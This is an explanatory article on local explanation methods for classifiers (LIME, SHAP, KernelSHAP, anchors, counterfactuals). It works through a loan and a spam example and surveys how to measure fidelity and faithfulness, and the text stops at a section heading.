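# LIME and other local explanations of classifiers: how faithful they are, and what survives translation into plain language

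## Explaining one decision of a black-box classifier

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or borrowers into likely or unlikely to repay. Engineers train classifiers on past cases, and many of the resulting models are too complicated for anyone to understand. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single output of such a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a method designed to work on any type of classifier. It produces a short list of inputs, each with a number showing how strongly and in which direction that input pushed the output. Organisations often turn these numbers into a sentence, a chart or a chat answer for people with no technical training.

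When a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant may ask why, and in some countries the bank must answer. India's Reserve Bank, for instance, requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a bank whose credit model consists of several hundred decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions). That bank could name the input that mattered most according to a local approximation, describe a change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer wrote afterwards. The applicant could receive any of these quite different kinds of answer under the heading "reasons for our decision".

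### Features, score and threshold

A classifier's inputs are called features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit classifier from 32,581 loan applications. Each application has eleven features, including the applicant's age, income, years in work and home ownership, and the size and purpose of the loan. The model combines four collections of decision trees with a neural network. It outputs a score, which here is the estimated probability that the borrower will default.

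Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, which Pratama and Tseng set at 0.362. They considered 0.5 unsuitable because only about 22% of the borrowers in their data had defaulted, and they chose the value that, on the training data, best balanced catching defaulters against sparing people who would repay. Applicants with scores of 0.35 and 0.37 therefore get different decisions, though the model rates them almost the same.

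Predicting a default is also different from refusing a loan. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may well accept a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. A good answer to "Why did I get this score?" can therefore be a poor answer to "Why did you refuse me?", and vice versa.

The running example is an invented bank whose classifier is small enough to check by hand. The classifier uses four features and counts risk in points, starting from 30. The bank refuses anyone who scores 36 or more.

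| Feature | Effect on the risk score | Share of applicants it applies to | The applicant's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | +14 if above £10,000 | half | £12,000 |
| Missed payment on record | +12 if there is one | a quarter | one |
| Time in current job | −4 if five years or more | half | eight years |
| Yearly income | −20 if £80,000 or more | a fifth | £30,000 |

The applicant scores 30 + 14 + 12 − 4 = 52, so the bank refuses her. She and the loan officer can see four facts about her and the number 52, but not the table.

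### Whole models and single predictions

Publishing the table would give a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across all cases. A local explanation covers one prediction. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), notes that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to individual customers, for example after a credit decision.

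Global and local explanations can disagree without either being wrong. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that is important to a model in general may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. In the invented bank, income has the largest effect, 20 points. But it has no effect for somebody earning £30,000, because a raise of £5,000 or £10,000 would not change the score.

The table is also an example of a model that is readable by design, meaning that its form is restricted to one a person can follow, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a three-rule model that uses age and number of past crimes to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation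 of a simple model is the model itself, so a model like this needs no separate explanation.

A black box can't be read this way. Rudin uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. Pratama and Tseng's combination of trees and a neural network is the first kind, and the invented bank's table, which would be clear if the bank released it, is the second. Either way, someone who can submit cases and record the outputs can still build an explanation from outside. This is a post-hoc explanation, made after training and separate from the model. It is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original.

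### Four kinds of local explanation

LIME imitates the classifier only in the neighbourhood of one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model, the surrogate, to those outputs, with the closest copies counting most. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" have weights in favour of the prediction and "no fatigue" has a weight against it. For the refused applicant, a surrogate that matched the classifier exactly around her case would have weights of +14 for debts, +12 for the missed payment, −4 for time in the job and 0 for income. A plus sign means "towards refusal", and every sign would flip if the bank had asked LIME to explain approval instead.

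SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, also gives each feature a signed number, known as its attribution, but it starts somewhere else. It takes the average score over all applicants and divides the distance from there to this applicant's score among her features. The division follows Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result among players: each feature receives the change in the expected score when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The average plus all the attributions equals the score. In the invented bank the average applicant scores 34, and the refused applicant's sum runs as follows:

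34 + 7 (debts) + 9 (missed payment) − 2 (time in job) + 4 (income) = 52

The debts get a SHAP value of 7 because they add 14 points to her score and 7 to the average applicant's. SHAP ranks the missed payment above the debts, whereas LIME ranked the debts first. Neither ranking is wrong. LIME's weight for the debts reflects how her score would change if she had no large debts. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and a missed payment is rarer than a large debt.

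*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule instead of a number for each feature. As long as the rule's conditions are met, the other features can vary and the classifier's answer almost always stays the same (at least 95% of the time in the paper's examples). One rule from its lending data was that a FICO score (a standard American credit score) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". The refused applicant's anchor would be "if debts are above £10,000 and income is below £80,000, refuse". Everybody who meets those conditions scores between 40 and 56, so the rule never fails, and it covers 40% of all applicants if the features vary independently. The rule leaves out the missed payment, although it lowered her score by 12 points, because her debts were enough for a refusal without it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)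 treats LIME and anchors as the two basic designs for imitating a classifier locally, one with a linear model and the other with a rule.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses somebody with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally the change is the smallest that works. In practice, a search program looks for a case with the opposite outcome and may not find the nearest one, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues explain in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). Which case is nearest also depends on how we choose to measure distance. The refused applicant would have got her loan with an income of £80,000 (32 points), or with debts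 of £10,000 and no missed payment (26 points), and the classifier does not determine which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help a person more than a single closest one, and that the choice should take account of what that person can change.

The LIME weights and SHAP values above explain the applicant's score of 52 points, but they don't include the threshold of 36. The anchor and the counterfactual explain the decision to refuse the applicant.

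### From the classifier to the reader's belief

Explaining a bank's refusal to an applicant takes three steps. First, a method such as LIME turns the classifier's behaviour into weights. Then a person, a template or a language model turns the weights into words or a display. Finally, the applicant reads the result and forms a belief about why the bank refused her. Pratama and Tseng built the first two steps into their credit system, which averages the SHAP and LIME attributions, passes the four highest-ranked features to a small language model, and instructs it to write two or three sentences without jargon or figures.

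Each link needs its own check. To check the link from classifier to weights, one has to query the classifier and see whether it behaves as the weights imply. Checking the link from weights to words requires only the weights and the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts from the text each feature's rank, its sign and its value in the case, and the system compares all three with the SHAP table. To check the link from words to belief, somebody has to find out what the reader now thinks. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, call this the reader's mental model and argue that an explanation's success depends on it as well as on the information the explanation contains. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, makes a related distinction, listing as separate principles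 that people should be able to understand an explanation and that it should correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

These checks must be separate because any one link can fail while the others are sound. The refused applicant's case can go wrong in three ways.

Suppose that most of the altered copies LIME makes of her application have incomes above £80,000. Income does matter in that range, so the surrogate gives it a weight of +16, ahead of her debts. The bank writes to her: "Your income counted against you more than anything else." The letter matches the weights, and she understands it. She finds a job that pays £40,000, waits until she has been there as long as she was in her old one, applies again with everything else unchanged, and scores 52.

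Now suppose the surrogate is right, with weights of +14, +12, −4 and 0, but the letter reads: "Your debts, a missed payment and the time you have spent in your current job counted against you." She believes it, but her eight years in the job had taken four points off her risk score. If she changes employer because of the letter, the score rises to 56.

Finally, suppose the weights are right and the letter describes them accurately: "Your debts counted against you more than anything else." She concludes that the bank will lend to her once the debts are gone, pays off all £12,000 and scores 38, which still means a refusal. She had assumed something the letter didn't say. Jacovi and colleagues expect readers to make such assumptions when an explanation leaves something out, and the assumptions may be false.

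Counterfactuals leave similar gaps, even though they name a definite change. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine an applicant aged 32 with $4,000 in her account, whose bank suggests that she reapply with $14,000. She works out that with a somewhat higher salary she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would also work. Whether these assumptions are true depends on the bank's classifier, and the suggestion covers only one combination of age, income and balance.

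## How LIME builds a local surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that are short enough to read and that match the classifier. Only a full description of a complicated classifier would match it on every input, and no one could follow that description. LIME instead gives a short account of one case, which need not match the classifier on distant cases. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants.

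The steps are easier to follow with a spam filter than with the bank example, because deleting a word is easier than altering an income. Suppose an email contains the words "free", "prize" and "click", and the filter outputs a spam probability of 0.8.

### From one email to a list of weights

LIME first records whether each word is present in the email (1) or absent (0), so the email becomes (1, 1, 1). This is the interpretable representation. The filter itself may convert every word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but LIME ignores those numbers. For an image, each 1 would stand for a visible superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.

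LIME then creates perturbed samples by picking at random how many of the 1s to keep, picking which ones, and setting the rest to 0. The sample (1, 0, 1) represents the email without "prize". LIME turns each sample back into an ordinary email, submits it to the filter and records the spam probability. Because LIME uses only these queries to learn about the classifier, it works on any type of classifier. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately.

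LIME gives each sample a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original email and σ is the bandwidth, so samples closer to the original count more. If D² is the number of deleted words and σ = 1, samples missing one, two or three words count 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 times as much as the original. With σ = 3, they count 0.89, 0.80 and 0.72 times as much, so distance matters much less.

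A real email may have a hundred words, and a list of a hundred weights explains little. LIME therefore keeps only K features, which it chooses with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. A heavy enough penalty forces every weight to zero. As LIME relaxes the penalty, features enter the model, and LIME stops when it has K of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the chosen features, so LIME discards those weights and refits the K features by weighted least squares. This finds the weights that minimize the total squared error, with each sample's squared error multiplied by how much that sample counts.

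In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L is the unfaithfulness of the surrogate near the case, and Ω is its complexity. For linear surrogates, L is the weighted sum of squared errors over all the samples:

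L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the case, in the form that the classifier uses | the email |
| x′ | the interpretable representation of the case | (1, 1, 1) |
| f | the classifier's output for one class | the spam probability |
| z′ | a perturbed sample, as 0s and 1s | (1, 0, 1) |
| z | the same sample, in the form that the classifier uses | the email without "prize" |
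| G | the family of models that may serve as surrogates | all weighted sums of the three words |
| g | one candidate from that family | one particular set of weights |
| πₓ(z) | how much sample z counts, exp(−D²/σ²) | 0.37 for one missing word, if σ = 1 |
| Ω(g) | the complexity of g | zero up to K words, infinite beyond |
| argmin | "the g that makes the following as small as possible" | |
| ξ(x) | the explanation, which is the winning g | the final list of weights |

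G could instead contain other models, such as small decision trees, with Ω measuring their depth. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models throughout, and their Ω is a hard limit that allows up to K features without penalty and rules out any more. The balance between accuracy and brevity therefore depends entirely on K. They suggested adapting K to what a reader can handle but kept it constant in their experiments. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. Lasso avoids this but may miss the best combination.

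### A worked example

Suppose the spam filter works like this, with z₁, z₂ and z₃ standing for "free", "prize" and "click":

f = 0.2 + 0.5·z₁·z₂ + 0.1·z₃

"Free" and "prize" add 0.5 only when they appear together, while "click" adds 0.1 whenever it appears. LIME has no access to this formula. Three words give only eight possible samples, so we can work out exactly which surrogate LIME would fit.

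First let all eight samples count equally. Each weight is then the average change in the filter's output when the word is added.

Four pairs of emails differ only in the word "free". Adding it raises the output by 0.5 in the two pairs that contain "prize" and changes nothing in the other two, so the average is 0.25. The same holds for "prize", and "click" gets 0.1. The full surrogate is

g = 0.075 + 0.25·z₁ + 0.25·z₂ + 0.1·z₃

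Now let only the original email and the three emails that lack a single word count. LIME has four outputs to match and four numbers to choose, so the fit is perfect. Deleting "free" takes the filter from 0.8 to 0.3, which makes its weight 0.5, and "prize" gets 0.5 as well:

g = −0.3 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂ + 0.1·z₃

| Words in the email | Filter | Surrogate, all samples equal | Surrogate, nearest samples only |
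|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, click | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| free, prize | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.7 |
| free, click | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| prize, click | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.3 |
| free | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.2 |
| prize | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.2 |
| click | 0.3 | 0.175 | −0.2 |
| none | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.3 |

The first surrogate is wrong by 0.125 on every email, including the one it is supposed to explain. The second is right on six of the eight and badly wrong on the other two, where it outputs negative probabilities. Other bandwidths give results in between. With σ = 1, "free" and "prize" get weights of 0.37 each, and the surrogate outputs 0.76 for the original email. Depending on the bandwidth, the weight of "free" can be anything from 0.25 to 0.5, even though the filter is the same.

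A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is about 0.68 for the first surrogate, 0.85 with σ = 1 and 1 for the second. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a classifier may be so non-linear, even near the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggested estimating each explanation's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing users the result. The software computes R² for each explanation, but R² covers only the samples that counted in the fit, so a surrogate can get a perfect score even if it gives "click" alone a probability of −0.2.

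With a limit of K = 2 and equal weighting, LIME would list "free" and "prize" but omit "click", even though deleting "click" always lowers the spam probability by 0.1.

### What a weight means

A LIME weight is how much the surrogate's output falls when one yes/no feature goes from 1 to 0 and the others stay the same. Ribeiro reads weights this way in *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016. In his example, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without those two words the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and Ribeiro reports that the actual probability is close to that. Anyone who can query the classifier can run this check.

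The spam surrogates do worse. The one that weights all samples equally predicts that deleting "free" will lower the probability by 0.25, but it actually falls by 0.5. It correctly predicts a fall of 0.5 when both "free" and "prize" are deleted. The surrogate fitted to the nearest samples is right about deleting either word alone, but predicts a fall of 1.0 for deleting both. No pair of word weights can get all of this right, because each word would need a weight of 0.5 while the two weights added up to 0.5. A weighted sum cannot represent an effect that depends on both words being present.

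A weight is also not a share of the prediction. The three weights add up to 0.6 in one surrogate and 1.1 in the other, but the filter's output is 0.8 in both cases. A positive weight doesn't mean that the word raises the filter's output by itself, since an email containing only "free" gets 0.2, the same as an empty one. The weights describe the filter, so they can't show whether "free" is really a sign of spam.

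LIME's weights are easier to interpret when the classifier is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a slightly simplified version of LIME, the average weights are then proportional to the classifier's slopes, though a poorly chosen bandwidth can make LIME miss an important feature. For linear text classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that a word's weight is roughly the classifier's coefficient for that word multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is high when the word is frequent in this document and rare in others.

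### Text, images and tables

The steps are the same for every kind of data, but "switching a feature off" means something different in each. The documentation of the LIME package, the software that accompanies the method, and the analyses of its code give these defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is 1 if | the word is present | the superpixel is visible | the value is in the same bin or category as the case |
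| To switch it off, LIME | deletes the word everywhere | paints over the superpixel | draws a value from elsewhere in the data's range |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The software also departs from the 2016 paper in how it chooses and fits features, with lasso only as an option. By default, for explanations of up to six features, it adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. For longer explanations, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which pulls weights slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this pull is negligible with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

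For text, LIME chooses how many words to delete uniformly at random, from one to all of them. For "I hate this movie", an example from Ribeiro's blog post, about a quarter of the samples lose one word, a quarter lose two, a quarter lose three and a quarter are empty. LIME then weights each sample by how many words are missing, regardless of which ones. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the default settings, "I hate movie" counts 0.87 times as much as the full sentence, "I movie" 0.50 times, "hate" 0.14 times and the empty text almost nothing. The bandwidth sets how quickly these weights fall as more words are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples, changing it changes the sign of a word's coefficient in the surrogate.

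For images, the 2016 paper greys out the hidden superpixels, while the current software fills each one with its average colour. Ribeiro and colleagues explained Inception's output for a picture that includes an acoustic guitar. The network's first choice was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, and the superpixels behind that choice showed the fretboard, which both instruments have. Hiding superpixels can't reveal every reason for a prediction. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that with many samples LIME's weights settle around fixed values. These are close to the sum, over each superpixel, of integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to each pixel.

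Tables need the most preparation, because there is no obvious way to remove a value such as income. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the people in the training data. For every sample, it picks a bin at random for each numerical feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The yes/no feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. For a categorical feature, such as whether somebody has a missed payment, LIME draws a value according to how common it is in the training data.

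For the refused loan applicant, this gives debts a weight of 9.3. Debts above £10,000 add 14 points, and half of all applicants have debts that large, so a bin boundary lies exactly at £10,000 and her £12,000 is in one of the upper two bins. Samples in her bin get the 14 points. Samples outside it are spread over three bins, one of which also gets the 14 points, so they average 4.7. The weight is the difference between 14 and 4.7.

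LIME also gives her income of £30,000 a weight, though a small raise would not change her score. Some of the samples outside her bin are in the top quarter of incomes. If four in five of those earn £80,000 or more, as four in five applicants in that quarter do, the average outside her bin falls to −5.3 points. Her income counts against her compared with the samples outside her bin, so its weight is +5.3. The missed payment keeps its weight of 12, and time in the job gets −2.7.

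With enough samples, default LIME gives her +12 for the missed payment, +9.3 for debts, +5.3 for income and −2.7 for time in the job. A surrogate that matched the classifier exactly around her case gave +12 for the missed payment, +14 for debts, nothing for income and −4 for time in the job. Both surrogates output exactly 52 for her, but their weights differ because default LIME compares her with people anywhere in the other bins, including some whose values are far from hers. Changing the bandwidth would not help, because this classifier adds up its features' contributions and LIME treats all samples outside her bin for a feature as equally distant on that feature.

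LIME's default bandwidth is wide. It grows with the number of columns, and the software's distance formula has 2σ² where the paper's has σ². As a result, a sample that differs from the applicant on every feature still gets 0.41 times the weight of her own case, however many columns the table has.

### KernelSHAP

SHAP averages over every order in which the features could become known, and with many features there are too many orders to try. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's gives the same answer, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes it in the terms that apply to LIME: KernelSHAP switches features on and off, queries the classifier and fits a linear model by least squares. The change is in how much each sample counts. If k of M features are on, the sample's weight is

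(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) · k · (M − k) ]

where "M choose k" is the number of ways to pick k features out of M. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at those two points. Lundberg and Lee call this match at the case itself local accuracy. LIME doesn't guarantee it, as the spam surrogate that outputs 0.675 instead of 0.8 shows.

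Between the two extremes, the weights depend little on how close a sample is to the case. With ten features, a sample that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a sample that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five. In LIME, the sample that keeps one feature would get the least weight of the three.

For the spam email, KernelSHAP gives 0.25 to "free", 0.25 to "prize" and 0.1 to "click". Added to the starting value of 0.2 for an empty email, these make 0.8, the classifier's score for the full email. LIME with equal weighting found the same three weights, but only because the 0.5 increase requires just two words, "free" and "prize". If it required all three, equal weighting would give each word 0.125 for it, and KernelSHAP would give each 0.167. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weighting with LIME's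 usual exponential one and found that the choice significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided.

Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weighting as a rule of thumb. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind that satisfy local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. The second is consistency, which means that if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. This is a good argument for using KernelSHAP to divide up a prediction fairly. It is less persuasive if you want to know what happens when one feature changes, because deleting "free" from the spam email lowers the probability by 0.5, not by its Shapley value of 0.25.

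Garreau and von Luxburg point out that KernelSHAP also doesn't use bins. The refused applicant's SHAP values were 9 for the missed payment, 7 for debts, 4 for income and −2 for time in the job. Each is exactly three quarters of the value default LIME gives her, because SHAP compares her with all applicants, including the quarter who share her bin or category, while LIME compares her only with the rest. The two methods therefore rank her features identically on a classifier that only adds up its features.

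### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a classifier uses. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. Both kinds of model are readable, so the researchers could see which words, at most ten, each model used for any review. LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that deleted the most influential words one by one did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

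This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right words. But the test checked only whether a word was on the list, not whether its weight had the right sign or size. In the spam example, both surrogates would score 100%. The test also required models simple enough to read, unlike the ones people need LIME for.

Two further tests used simulated users. In one, the researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and tested whether each explanation would reveal that a prediction depended on them. In the other, they added ten misleading features to the training data and built pairs of models whose accuracy was almost equal on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The simulated user had to pick the better model from explanations of a few predictions. LIME beat the alternatives in both tests, but the simulated users followed fixed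 rules, so they could not misread an explanation as a person might.

The first test with real people used newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages, which contain giveaways unrelated to religion. For example, the word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A second classifier learned from a version with many of these giveaways removed. The researchers also collected 819 web pages for each class to test the classifiers on new material.

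| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the newsgroup test data | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on the new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the newsgroup test data. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared explanations from both classifiers for six messages, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and a hundred of them took part in each version of the test. They were good at finding the better classifier, and did best with LIME explanations for messages that an algorithm had selected to cover many different important words. They also did well with the simpler word-deletion method, so part of the benefit came from seeing any list of influential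 words.

In a follow-up, workers crossed out words that they thought the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten workers started, and three rounds produced 250 classifiers. Each took under eleven minutes of work in total, and accuracy on the web pages improved. When workers saw the selected messages, they removed about 200 words over the rounds leading to each classifier, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words.

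Both tasks relied on the workers already knowing that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position because she sees one explanation of one decision, has no second classifier to compare it with, and may not know which facts predict default. Later studies have examined what people without technical training understand in situations more like hers.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier and how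 they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, even for such a small group. Some of it may come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. The researchers chose graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task requires some idea of how a classifier can learn an accidental pattern. The flaw also suited LIME, because its image explanations consist of patches of the photograph, and snow fills a patch.

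## Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and informativeness

An explanation can be good in several ways. LIME's R² score, the 2016 test on reviews and the test with newsgroup messages each checked a different quality, and an explanation can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. Researchers have four terms for the different qualities but use them inconsistently, and some write "fidelity" for what others call faithfulness.

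| Quality | Question | What a checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | Do the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's around the case? | Two sets of outputs |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what the classifier actually responds to? | The explanation and the classifier's behaviour when features change |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince a person? | The explanation and the person's expectations |
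| Informativeness | Does the explanation reveal anything about the classifier's behaviour beyond the prediction itself? | What a reader can rule out before and after receiving it |

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "external fidelity" for how well an explanation's outputs agree with the classifier's, and "internal fidelity" for how well the explanation matches the way the classifier reaches its decisions. They warn that external fidelity doesn't guarantee internal fidelity.

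### Where the four come apart

Suppose the invented bank's form also asks whether the applicant has ever paid a late-payment fee. The classifier ignores the answer, but everyone with a missed payment has paid a fee, and nobody else has. If LIME's perturbed samples kept this pattern, a surrogate that gave +12 to the fee and 0 to the missed payment would match the classifier on every sample. It would have perfect fidelity (an R² of 1) but would be unfaithful. Deleting the missed payment from the applicant's record would lower her score from 52 to 40, while deleting the fee would not change it.

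The two features don't have to match exactly. If they disagree for two applicants in a hundred, one in each direction, a surrogate that uses the fee instead of the missed payment but is otherwise correct still has an R² of 0.98 across all applicants.

Default LIME would avoid this mistake because it draws each feature separately, so some samples have a fee but no missed payment. Such applicants don't exist, which causes other problems. A sampler that produced only realistic applicants would bring the ambiguity back.

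An explanation can also be convincing and false. The bank might write, "You asked for a large loan for someone on your income." That sounds reasonable, but this classifier doesn't use the size of the loan, so if the applicant asks for half as much, she will score 52 again. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes how training a text generator on explanations written by people can produce such explanations. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its text is true of the classifier. Where faithfulness has legal consequences, the paper argues, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

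An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. LIME correctly showed that the classifier trained on wolves and huskies relied on snow, which is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. Anyone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have rejected a true one. Asking people whether an explanation convinces them therefore measures its plausibility and provides little evidence of its faithfulness.

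Finally, an explanation can be true but uninformative. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the classifier's output. If the applicant already knows that she scored 52, "Your score was 52" is perfectly faithful but useless. A less obvious example is "One more penny of income would not have changed your score." This is true of the bank's classifier, but also of almost any classifier made of decision trees, because their outputs change only at cut-off points. She can rule out only a cut-off exactly at her own income.

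### Matching outputs on perturbed samples

The usual measure of local fidelity is R². Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), who test a new type of surrogate in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compute it as

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for a perturbed sample, g(z) is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the classifier's average output over the samples. A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate that always outputs the average gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

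This formula counts all samples equally, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, like LIME, give nearby samples more weight when they fit the surrogate. A weighted R² multiplies each squared term by the sample's weight and uses a weighted average for f̄. The spam surrogate fitted to the nearest samples had a weighted R² of 1, but its unweighted R² over all eight possible emails is −0.27, so a surrogate that always output the average would do better.

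R² also can't show whether the classifier relies on the late fee or the missed payment if the two always change together in the samples. It can be low even when the surrogate's errors are tiny, if the classifier's output barely varies over the samples. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* points out that LIME implementations don't seem to hold back samples for testing, although doing so is standard in machine learning. The surrogate may therefore get a high R² by fitting the quirks of a small set of samples.

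Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) built a set of measures called LEAF, which they describe in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. For local fidelity, they check how often the surrogate and the classifier assign the same class to the perturbed samples. They warn that this favours LIME, because LIME chooses its surrogate to fit just such samples. They therefore added other measures, including these two:

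- **Local concordance** is 1 minus the gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's for the case itself, using only the features that the reader is shown.
- **Prescriptivity** tests the explanation as advice. LEAF finds the smallest change that would bring the case to the decision threshold according to the surrogate, makes that change, and checks how close the classifier's own output is to the threshold.

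In one example, Amparore and colleagues explained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicted from ten personal characteristics whether somebody often consumes caffeine. They limited each explanation to four features and ran each method 50 times. LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. Despite its lower fidelity, SHAP had the better local concordance, 0.949 against LIME's 0.78, and its explanation was the better guide to changing the classifier's decision.

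The refused loan applicant shows how advice based on LIME can fail. Default LIME gave her weights of +12 for the missed payment and +5.3 for her income. According to the surrogate, clearing the missed payment and moving into another income bin would lower her score from 52 to 34.7, just under the limit of 36. But if her new income is still below £80,000, the classifier scores her at 40 and the bank refuses her again.

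Amparore and colleagues also compared six types of classifier on the caffeine data. Fidelity was high for linear and logistic models and, with LIME, for the random forest. The two most accurate classifiers, a small neural network and a support vector classifier, had the least trustworthy explanations, with very poor fidelity for every explanation method tested.

### Recovering features known to matter

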